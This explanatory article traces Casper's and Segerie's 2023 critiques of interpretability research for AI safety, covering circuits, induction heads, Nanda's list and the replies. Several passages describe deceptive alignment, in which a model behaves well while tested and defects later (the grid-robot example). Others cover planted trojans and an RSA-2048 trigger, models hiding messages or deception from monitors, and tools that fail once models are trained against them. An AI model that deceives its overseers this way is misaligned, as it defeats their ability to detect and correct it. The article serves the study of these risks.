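# Casper's and Segerie's 2023 critiques of interpretability as a route to AI safety

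## What interpretability was expected to do for AI safety before 2023

Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its inputs, outputs and internal workings. By the end of 2022, many people working on the risks of advanced AI considered it one of the most promising ways to address them. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began a twelve-part series in which he argued that the field should judge its tools by whether they help with useful tasks. In August Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, in which he disputed nearly every reason for expecting such research to make AI safer and argued that much of the effort should go elsewhere. Both were challenging hopes that had built up over roughly five years and were based on a handful of technical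 ideas.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, until the network's outputs score well on many examples. The resulting procedure exists only as these weights, not as code written by a programmer, and people can learn almost nothing by reading them.

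A feature is a property of the input, such as "a dog" or "French text", that the network represents internally. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can study them one at a time. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found detectors for edges and curves in its early layers and for wheels and floppy ears in later ones. A feature can be represented by a single neuron or by a particular combination of neurons, which they call a direction.

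A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together perform one identifiable task. InceptionV1 has one that detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, one pathway detects heads facing left, a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Both then feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues presented their general claims as speculative and acknowledged that researchers were divided over whether networks consist of meaningful features. They proposed, as a test, that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They went further with a circuit that detects curves, setting all its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

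Superposition makes a network's weights harder to read. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues traced a related case in which one layer contains a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They explained that a layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that the features sharing a neuron seldom occur together. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Researchers later developed tools to try to separate these features, above all the sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a model's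 activity into many features, few of them active at once).

### Feature visualization, probes and ablation

Researchers had several ways of finding out what a part of a network does. In feature visualization, they start with an image of random noise and change it step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that this produces pictures of cats, foxes and cars for the cat-and-car neuron just described. Without constraints on the image, the process produces high-frequency noise not found in photographs, while very strong constraints make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Another neuron seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images and a check against real photographs suggested that it responds mostly to fur texture, though a photograph of a spoon also activated it.

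A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to extract one piece of information. They might record a language model's activations on a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, then train a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how its behaviour changes, can help answer that second question. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, and measured how much worse the model became at using earlier text to predict later text. But ablation can mislead, as Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, found when it studied how a small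 language model works out which of two people named in a sentence should be mentioned next. When its researchers removed the influence of the circuit that seemed mainly responsible, the model could still do the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate.

### Mechanistic interpretability and the induction head

All of these methods belong to interpretability, as do the heat maps that mark which pixels influenced an image classifier's output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that starts from small internal parts of a network and works up to the algorithm the network runs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the branch's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode, and lists a strong motivation towards AI safety as one of its distinguishing features.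 Most of the safety hopes concerned this branch, although people often wrote just "interpretability" when they stated them.

The standard example in mechanistic interpretability is the induction head. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens so far. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A comes up again, an induction head copies B from the earlier passage, making it a more likely prediction. This requires two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second uses those records to find a position directly after an earlier A, and copies the token there. The rule works for any A and B, even in a string of random tokens, so it cannot be a memorised table of common word pairs. It also produces characteristic mistakes. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, Olsson and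 colleagues found that models which had formed induction heads became much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Their larger thesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this as the gap between the model's error on the 50th token and on the 500th. Early in training, the gap widened abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed at the same time. Single-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, never showed this jump. They did show it when the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough.

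The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations, as they acknowledged. In 2022, the role of the field's best-understood circuit was therefore well established in toy models but still a reasonable conjecture in the models people used.

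### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) provides much of the reason why people worried about catastrophe should care how a network works internally. It describes a failure called deceptive alignment, which ordinary testing would miss. Suppose that training produces a model with a goal of its own, different from the one its developers are training for. According to the paper, the model serves its own goal best by behaving, for now, exactly as the developers wish if three conditions hold: its goal reaches beyond the current round of training, it has some idea of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to go away at some point.

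The paper gives a toy example in which a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they correct it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, the developers see nothing to correct, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

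Test results alone therefore cannot expose a model that behaves well whenever its developers test it. More realistic tests help only to the extent that the model cannot tell them from real use, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists several differences it might notice, including longer running times and a good opportunity to defect. The paper says that all of this was hypothetical in 2019, and it leaves open how likely the three conditions were. The possibility was still a reason to examine something other than behaviour. Redwood Research hoped that mature interpretability techniques would distinguish two systems with identical outputs on the entire training set, one helpful "for the right reasons" and the other deceiving its developers.

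### Nanda's list

In November 2019, Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, saw four ways in which interpretability research could help make AGI safe, and put auditing first. By 2022 many more arguments for interpretability were in circulation. In March of that year, Neel Nanda gathered all those he had heard in *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would reduce the risks of AI.

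Nanda, then at Anthropic, spent one to three hours on the post and warned that he had not thought hard about the categories. He promises 19 arguments in the introduction, but the *Longlist* contains 20. They fall roughly into the groups below, with each argument's original position in brackets.

| Purpose | Entries |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Speeding up other alignment research (1); better prediction of future systems (2); evidence for or against theorised threats (6); forecasting sudden jumps (17) |
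| Checking a system | Auditing (3); auditing for deception (4); intervening when misalignment shows up during training (18); auditing a training run (19) |
| Shaping what training produces | Improving human feedback (7); informed oversight (8); interpretability tools in the loss function (9); eliciting what a model knows but may not report (20) |
| Changing how people and institutions act | Trust between rival developers (5); norms for deployment (10); regulation (11); two shifts in the culture of machine learning (12, 13) |
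| Other | Understanding a black box must surely help somehow (14); microscope AI (15); training AIs to interpret other AIs (16) |

Five of these entries became the centre of the later dispute.

According to "Better prediction of future systems" (2), interpretability may reveal something like scientific laws for how machine learning systems work and how their mechanisms change with scale, so that researchers can extrapolate from present systems to future ones. Nanda's example was the induction head, which forms suddenly and so shows that a model may gain capabilities rapidly during training.

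"Auditing" (3) means checking a system for misalignment after training and deploying it only if the check gives confidence that it is safe. Nanda called this a mulligan, a golf term for a second try at a bad shot. *How interpretability can be impactful*, a post from July 2022, adds that if the check fails, the developers try to correct the fault or discard the model and start again. "Auditing for deception" (4) requires less. Nanda thought it might be possible just by looking at random parts of a model and identifying their features and circuits, and he saw it as a fallback if interpretability proved harder than he hoped.

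Entry 9 is a proposal to add an interpretability tool to the loss function, the score that training minimises, so that training favours models whose inner workings look aligned. In the ambitious version, the tool is so good that training cannot produce a model that satisfies it without being aligned. In the modest version, training could produce a misaligned model that fools the tool, but this would be harder, so training would tend to favour aligned models.

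In Microscope AI (15), developers train a system to do something complex, study how it does it, and then do it themselves, without deploying an agent. *Zoom In* described one of its findings as "perhaps" a small success of this sort. InceptionV1 contains detectors for places where fine detail meets blur, and the researchers had not anticipated that this would be a useful cue to the edges of objects.

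A small discussion group rated the first 19 entries on Nanda's list. The general benefit to alignment research ranked first, auditing for deception second and auditing third. Prediction ranked seventh, using interpretability tools in the loss function thirteenth and microscope AI seventeenth. Nanda asked readers not to take these scores seriously, and they are not a survey of the field, but they do show which uses of interpretability one group of enthusiasts found most promising.

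Supporters of interpretability also disagreed among themselves. Nanda favoured using it for auditing and doubted that any tool would keep working if models were trained against it. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented internally, so even if its outputs revealed nothing wrong, it might be easy to catch by inspecting its internals. He compared the model to a person whose mind advanced aliens can read. One reader replied that if the model were very capable, the humans reading its mind would be more like five-year-olds than advanced aliens.

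The alignment researcher Rohin Shah preferred using interpretability in training to using it for audits, and his comment under the *Longlist* contains probably the sharpest early objection to auditing. He argued that if an audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If the audit finds that the model is lethal, its developers hold it back and somebody less careful builds another. Auditing therefore helps only if the findings persuade other people and they use the time gained, whereas a tool used in training could remove the model's deception. Others replied that every major laboratory might come to use the same auditing tools. A year later Shah acknowledged that he had undersold auditing, since developers who know that a rival audits its models deeply may feel less pressure to race.

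### The field in early 2023

In February 2023, Casper traced some of the AI safety community's interest in interpretability to *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that published *Feature Visualization* in 2017 and *Zoom In* in 2020. He described 2022 as the turning point, with a massive surge of work on interpretability tools and several efforts to bring in many more people. He cited a database of 5,199 papers to show the size of the wider literature.

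The paper count comes from Jacovi (2023), *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, which combined a keyword search with curated reading lists and then followed citations, up to the end of 2022. Jacovi's definition includes almost any article about explaining the behaviour of AI systems, including work in medicine, law and psychology, and most of those papers have nothing to do with reverse-engineering a network or with catastrophic risk. The count supports Casper's point that interpretability had become a large field, but it is a poor guide to the size of the part that safety researchers were counting on.

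Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) called for applicants on 27 October in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. The organisers expected to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for about a month that winter to explain how language models produce particular behaviours. They thought a group that large could now do reliable work because Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, an algorithm that turns a proposed explanation into a large set of tests that can reject it but not confirm it.

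The organisers called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising directions for preventing an AI takeover. They also conceded that Redwood had chosen the behaviours it had explained so far because they looked easy, and that almost no interesting model behaviour had yet been explained, even in models that were tiny for the time.

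## Casper's case for judging interpretability by useful tasks, February to June 2023

Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* on 9 February 2023 with the claim, which he admitted was bait, that interpretability research was not very productive inside or outside AI safety and might stay that way. He knew the literature well, having written *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) with three others. *Toward Transparent AI* reviewed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks.

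In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper argued that a good score on a test set can hide overfitting, bias or deception, and may even reward them. Interpretability tools could catch such faults, and he did not object to that aim. But he argued that if these tools were on track to help with highly intelligent systems, engineers should already find some of them useful on current systems, and mostly they did not.

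### What counts as evidence

Casper blamed this mainly on how researchers check their interpretations. There is no known correct account of what a network is doing to compare against, so researchers often look at a result and judge that it makes sense. Others use measures devised for a particular study that have little to do with any practical problem. Casper wanted researchers to show that an interpretation helps somebody do something useful.

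Suppose a researcher visualizes a neuron and the picture looks like dogs. Casper considered it only a hypothesis that the neuron detects dogs. He thought that finding that the neuron responds to photographs of dogs was still weak evidence, because the neuron could be doing something much more complicated. He was satisfied only if ablating the neuron changed the network as the interpretation predicted, for instance by removing its ability to recognize dogs.

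To show that he was not picking easy targets, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title that was accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. He found four and judged that none of them tied its method to anything of practical value. Four papers are a small sample of a field with thousands, and Casper was the only judge, although he also criticised an earlier paper of his own on the same grounds.

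Casper accepted three kinds of useful task. People can use an interpretation to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, to control the model by editing it, or to write a simpler program that replaces it.

In *EIS II* (2023), Casper also argued that interpretability tools should be judged by the same standard as any other method for the same task, however clever the tools are. Casper imagined two researchers who want to repair an image classifier that labels some Black people as gorillas, as Google's did in 2015. One traces the neurons and weights involved and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When somebody edits the model accordingly, it starts to label many gorillas as humans. The other researcher knows nothing about neural networks but notices that the training data contain very few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the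 problem.

He invented the outcome of this story, so it illustrates the rule but isn't evidence for it. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, and that people may have been right to judge them leniently while the technology matured.

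### The trojan benchmark

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) also built the kind of test Casper was asking for. They planted trojans in an image classifier and measured how well interpretability tools helped people find them. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training data. After they relabelled some photographs of forks as cicadas, for example, the network classified about 31% of new photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Four of the 12 triggers were everyday objects like forks, four were small patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans.

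Trojans resemble the faults that test data miss. If no test image contains the trigger, the network passes the test however badly it would behave in use. But the researchers know what they planted, so they can check whether an interpretation is correct, which is rarely possible with a natural fault.

Casper thought that finding trojans was technically almost the same problem as finding deceptive alignment. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in May 2023, he described a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody had been able to factor. No tester could supply that input, so people would have to look for the fault inside the model. Casper credited the example to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One reader of the sequence objected that a trojaned model behaves very differently when its trigger appears, whereas deception depends more on how a model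 reasons and may not produce such an abrupt change.

Casper and colleagues tested nine feature synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two new. These methods construct images that push the network towards a particular output. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best images for each trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods.

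On average, no single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the style trojans. The group that saw the results of all the methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues concluded that the field should build a toolbox instead of searching for one perfect tool. They also found that images made for individual internal neurons helped less than images made for the faulty output. This suggests that studying a few selected neurons may be a poor way to understand a network's overall behaviour.

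Sixteen other methods, which mark the pixels that influenced a decision, had an easier task. They had access to images containing the trigger and only had to highlight it, but most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

The scores for feature synthesis are probably too low, because the people in the survey did not know how the methods worked. One image made for the fork trojan looked like spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and they chose "bowl". Casper thought he would have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork. But networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. The three best methods were also the team's own, including the strongest of the seven existing ones, which Casper had helped to develop. Filan wondered why anyone should expect feature synthesis to find trojans at all, since asking for an image that the network calls a dog will probably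 produce a dog. Casper agreed that these methods might miss the most insidious faults, but thought it was too early to give up on them when hardly anyone had benchmarked them.

### Four charges against mechanistic interpretability

Casper's harshest criticism was of mechanistic interpretability, which the AI safety community had focused on. He accused its researchers of cherry-picking results, studying toy tasks, using methods that did not scale and producing nothing engineers could use. He wrote that every paper he discussed had at least one of these problems.

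As an example of cherry-picking, he compared the clear pictures at the top of *Feature Visualization* with typical ones from a public collection, which are much harder to make out. He also asked why researchers needed synthesized pictures if they then checked them against real photographs. In a 2020 experiment, people had predicted neurons' responses better from photographs than from synthesized pictures. A reader replied that synthesized pictures can reveal which aspect of a photograph a neuron responds to. Casper agreed that they were a useful supplement but thought tests on real tasks would have made a much stronger case.

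His main example of a toy task came from Redwood Research's study of how GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019, predicts which of two names comes next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model sentences that stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

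They explained this with a circuit of 26 attention heads that follows a three-step rule. It finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the name that is left. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat, others then steer attention away from "John", and the last ones copy the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues neutralised every head outside the circuit, the circuit retained 87% of the model's margin in favour of the right name.

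Casper tried the rule on a different passage. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie would like roller skates, and the text continues, "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie are each named twice and Alice once, so the rule removes Bob and Charlie and outputs "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie", so it must have some other way of finding an indirect object.

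This shows how much of the model's ability Wang and colleagues left unexplained, though it does not refute them, since they studied sentences built from 15 templates with two names each. One of their own experiments also suggests this gap. They added a sentence in which Mary has a good day, so that both names occurred twice before the blank. The rule removes both names, leaving no answer. As the circuit suggested, the model did worse, preferring the wrong name 23% of the time instead of less than 1%, but it still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time. The experiment also counts in favour of Wang and colleagues, because they had predicted behaviour on new inputs, the first kind of useful task on Casper's list. They acknowledged that somebody could have found these sentences without the circuit.

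Casper also worried that a circuit might perform a task in isolation even if the full network didn't use it. Researchers had shown in 2020 that deleting the weights that hurt performance on a task could turn a network with random weights into a smaller one that did the task. Wang and colleagues checked for this problem by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. For most choices of heads, the two remained similar, but for some they differed by almost as much as the model's original margin.

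Casper complained that papers like this did not explain how the task was chosen. Wang and colleagues did explain that they picked theirs partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". This supports his deeper objection. If people can easily write a program for a task, they don't need a neural network, and he expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to have much less obvious mechanisms. Researchers still find the task convenient, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also studies GPT-2 small choosing between two names.

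### Automation, patience and exploratory work

Because Casper thought mechanistic interpretability scaled poorly, he concluded that the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise was automating the generation of hypotheses about a network's algorithm. A mechanistic explanation requires forming such a hypothesis and then testing it. He thought causal scrubbing, Redwood's testing method, had made the testing tractable. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), he compared forming the hypothesis to writing a program from a specification, inferring one from examples of its inputs and outputs, or translating one from another programming language. Computer scientists had long found all three hard. Mechanistic researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks for which a person could guess the program.

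One reader thought full automation was a slightly too high bar because human thought is so useful. For this reader, it would be enough if the human labour required grew much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. Filan questioned the comparison with programming, since interpretability researchers have the specification, the examples and the weights all at once. He also mentioned type checkers, which give programmers useful information about their code without explaining all of it. Casper liked the idea but knew of few examples for neural networks. According to Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by late 2025 AI agents could carry out interpretability research when instructed, and the bottleneck had shifted to reviewing and trusting their work.

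To illustrate the lack of useful applications, Casper listed several feats, all of which researchers had already achieved with other methods, and asked readers how impressed they would be if mechanistic interpretability researchers achieved them. The feats included rediscovering trojans and debugging a model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood, gave three reasons why useful tools might not be visible yet. Researchers may have a clear plan that depends on components nobody has built. They may just have a rough idea that this sort of work has to help eventually. Or they may do the research because it is interesting, prestigious or paid. A clear plan would not have worried Greenblatt, because people could check whether the research was on track. But Greenblatt thought many researchers were relying on the rough idea, and was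 somewhat worried that this would lead to very poor allocation of resources.

When Casper asked for an example of a clear plan, Neel Nanda suggested the work on superposition. He said researchers had to understand superposition before they could grapple with circuits in language models, which was why Anthropic's team was focusing on it. That is a good reason not to expect tools at once, but the work would still have to lead to useful tools eventually to pass Casper's test. Casper also complained that the safety community had made too little use of earlier research on much the same problem, which other researchers called "entanglement".

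Casper accepted exploratory work, pointing out that engineers play with toy models all the time, but he objected that it took up most of the effort in mechanistic interpretability. He asked researchers who did it to say openly that their work was exploratory and to explain how it might lead to practical methods. In the interview with Filan, he gave three reasons for stressing applications: powerful AI might arrive soon, the safety community already leaned heavily towards basic science, and practical tests show whether a field is making progress. A reader of the sequence replied that scientists have often solved real problems with theories that began as solutions to toy ones. Casper had no objection in principle, but he saw no clear trend towards competitive tools after about six years of work on circuits.

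### The two reverse-engineering challenges

In February, Casper also set two challenges to test whether mechanistic methods would work on problems that their users had not chosen. For each, he trained a small network on labels produced by a secret rule, and contestants had to recover the rule and explain the network's mechanism. He and Nanda offered $1,500 in charitable donations as prizes. By June, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved both, the second with reservations. The basic solution to each took them about 24 working hours.

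The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes and agreed with the secret rule on about 96% of test images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn examined a layer of 200 neurons near the output. They plotted the images along the two directions in which the neurons' activations varied most, and the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms. Feature visualization suggested that this was because 48 neurons responded to a particular handwritten 1 and another 31 responded to its negative (the same image with light and dark reversed). The other 121 did nothing useful. If either group responded strongly enough, the network chose class 1.

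They then suppressed each group in turn. Without the neurons for the negative, the network did no better than chance on images that resembled the negative, but almost as well as before on images that resembled the 1. Suppressing the other group had the opposite effect. They also used causal scrubbing, exchanging activations between images wherever their explanation implied that this should make no difference. After these exchanges, 93 to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

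Casper's secret rule compared each image with the handwritten 1 by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images with a very small or very large total got the label 1, and the rest got 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had written their version as a range of values for the sum of *x*(*c* − ½), where *x* is a pixel of the image and *c* the matching pixel of the handwritten 1. If every *c* is 0 or 1, the two rules are equivalent, because |*x* − *c*| equals *c* − 2*x*(*c* − ½).

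In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The win was less clear than that, because he had given contestants the image of the handwritten 1 as a hint, and another person used it to find the rule just by playing with the model. Casper regretted the hint but was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

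The second network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models. It took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper's program labelled each pair by adding and subtracting points according to several conditions, such as whether *x*² was less than 200√*y*, and taking the sign of the total. Plotted on a grid, the labels formed irregular stripes and regions with curved edges. The network trained on half of the pairs and labelled about 97% of the others correctly.

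Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no sign of this program in the network. The attention heads had little effect. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fixed each head's attention at its average, the network gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs. Its answers depended almost entirely on the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts its inputs. In effect, each value of *x* and *y* added a learned amount to two totals, and the network output 1 only if both totals passed a threshold. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes on the grid in compressed form and filled in the missing pairs by interpolation. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's program from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

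They did not see this as a loss for mechanistic interpretability, since they had worked out most of what the model was doing. Casper had asked for the program, so he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He would also have liked an explanation of why the network made mistakes near the curved edges when it had learned the stripes so well.

Both solutions came sooner than Casper had expected, and he wanted future challenges to use problems that were not toys. A reader defended toy problems as an easy way to try out immature methods and isolate one difficulty at a time. But Casper thought that hand-picked toy tasks had encouraged a harmful belief that neural networks learn neat programs. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, people could understand a network's mechanism perfectly and still learn little about its subject, which would weaken the case for microscope AI. He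 expected very limited progress in explaining larger networks on tasks not selected for the purpose. He cited theoretical work in support, but his own two challenges are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the transformer was tiny and its rule arbitrary, and the image classifier had learned a coherent mechanism that two people could find and test.

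## Segerie's critique of August 2023 and the replies to it

Segerie began by rereading Casper's sequence, which he found illuminating. Casper wanted interpretability researchers to prove their tools on useful tasks, but Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on 17 August 2023, that whatever people hope to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it.

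Segerie admitted at the start that he had "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong", because he wanted readers to dispute precise points. He also said that nobody held some of the ideas he attacked, and that some researchers should keep working on interpretability.

Segerie worked through all 20 entries on Nanda's list. His most common complaint was that interpretability was not the most direct way to the goal. For regulation and norms for deployment, for instance, he thought tests of a model's behaviour would be enough. He pointed to a paper with 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do, none of which mentioned interpretability.

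Nanda had hoped that interpretability would help people predict future systems, citing induction heads as an example. Segerie replied that researchers had noticed the sudden jump in ability associated with induction heads by other means, tracking the model's error during training and testing how well it copied random strings of tokens, and that interpretability only explained the jump afterwards. He asked for a counterexample, and suggested that anyone curious about future systems should read the latest conference papers instead. One reader answered that nobody expected present tools to predict anything, but that people who had fully reverse-engineered GPT-4 could say how far such systems might improve. The reader was defending the long-term goal and didn't dispute Segerie's account of what interpretability had achieved so far.

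Segerie objected to microscope AI for a different reason. If a fact is already on the internet, nobody needs to extract it from a model. If it isn't, discovering it will probably require experiments or active thinking, and therefore a model that acts as an agent, which the plan was supposed to avoid. He allowed that the fact might instead be a deep pattern that the model absorbs from its training data without exploring, but he suspected that a model able to do this would already be dangerously capable. He called this reasoning fuzzy and was quite uncertain about the conclusion.

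Segerie was somewhat excited about only one use of interpretability, latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. Realistic inputs that do this are hard to construct, so in the latent version developers disturb the model's internal activations instead. Segerie wanted somebody to test the idea, though he saw no guarantee that it would prevent deception.

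### Auditing for deception

Segerie considered auditing for deception the main motive for interpretability research, but thought such auditing was out of reach. Nanda had suggested that looking at random parts of a model might be enough. Segerie gave the example of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names, and said he could not see how understanding it would help anyone find deception.

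To show how far the field had to go, Segerie used a scale of eight levels of interpretability by Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The levels are roughly a list of what people would want from interpretability. According to Segerie, only levels 7 and 8 offer any way to combat deception, but researchers had reached level 2 and had already met negative results at level 4. He also quoted Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

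Segerie also borrowed Charlie Steiner's objection that an audit that finds a fault helps only if the developers understand the fault well enough to fix it. If they train the model again without fixing the mistake, they will probably get the same result.

Segerie preferred to monitor what models write. He did not think a network could plan a takeover in a single forward pass, the run through its layers that produces one token. Fabien Roger had proposed that the first models capable of such a plan would have to write out some of their reasoning, probably in English, where people could read it. Roger gave this hypothesis a 20% chance. Segerie put it nearer 60% and wanted developers and regulators to make it more likely, for example by preventing models from hiding messages in ordinary text. He also liked cognitive emulation, in which several weaker models do the work of a strong one by sending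 each other messages in plain English, but he expected it to be extremely hard to engineer and thought nobody would adopt it.

In a comment under Segerie's post, Hubinger called it well done but mostly disagreed with it. He complained that Segerie had quoted him on why detecting deception with interpretability is hard but had left out his view that the other methods are even harder. He argued that a model need not write its deception down legibly. Even if it did, developers would still have to do something about it, and training the model to stop might just make it better at hiding the deception. Interpretability, he thought, might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they wanted.

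Hubinger's doubts about written reasoning are well founded, and Segerie himself cited evidence that models' explanations can be unfaithful. But Hubinger's hopes for interpretability face the same difficulty because, as Nanda had warned, a tool may stop working once models are trained against it. Hubinger's further argument, that people would probably need interpretability to build good safety evaluations, avoids this problem. If he was right, the behavioural tests Segerie preferred would depend on the research he wanted to shrink.

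### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the idea of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each for danger. Segerie thought it was doomed from the start. He argued that a feature is neither good nor bad in itself, and compared the plan to judging molecules by the danger of their individual atoms. For example, if a visualization of one channel in a network looks like a gun, the network may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a dangerous object.

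Segerie worried about high-level behaviour such as hacking, sycophancy and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Situational awareness probably includes knowing the date, the location and what users currently need. Removing these features would make the model less competitive.

Segerie also complained that researchers had never properly defined a feature. Because of superposition, they couldn't study neurons one at a time. They would have to examine sets of neurons, or every direction in the space of activations, and there are far too many of these. Researchers had already built tools that automatically label the neurons of vision models, but he saw no sign that these tools had changed how anyone made such models safer.

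The alignment researcher Abram Demski was considering interpretability work himself and read Segerie's post to give it "a chance to talk me out of it", but he was mostly unpersuaded. He agreed about enumerative safety, at least in the version that Segerie attacked. But he thought much of the rest was a complaint that existing work was unimpressive, which is a weak objection to the theories of impact because researchers could do better work. His own plan resembled the idea of finding the part of a model that holds its goal and replacing that goal with a better one, which Segerie had called promising and barely criticised.

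Demski's reply answers the complaint about vision models but not the one about the gun. Better tools would produce a cleaner list of features, but someone would still have to decide which features were dangerous. The lack of a definition seems less serious because, as another reader pointed out, biologists have learned a great deal using "gene" and "species", which are also fuzzy concepts.

### Opportunity cost and harm

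Segerie thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a six-week course in engineering skills for alignment research, were on interpretability. Apart Research, another training organisation, drew about three times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its other hackathons. Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, said he had steered too many people towards interpretability himself.

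One of ARENA's organisers objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that the organisers had not required them to relate to safety. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work on it. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research.

In their review of the course, O'Rourke and McDougall partly agreed with Segerie. Interpretability had taken up far more time than any other approach to alignment, and they planned to spend more time on adversarial training and scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people cannot easily check). They thought newcomers liked interpretability partly because courses such as ARENA supplied so much teaching material on it. The count of 14 out of 16 is therefore better evidence of what the courses taught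 than of how experienced researchers divided their time. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were doing too much interpretability.

Segerie also feared that interpretability could do harm. He remembered spending five hours on induction heads and feeling afterward that he understood much more than he did. Companies could exploit the same feeling to make dangerous work look responsible. Published insights could also make AI more capable. Engineers can easily measure whether a change makes a model faster but have no clear measure of safety, so he expected them to find ways to improve capabilities sooner than ways to improve safety. He later decided that he had probably been wrong about the danger from published insights.

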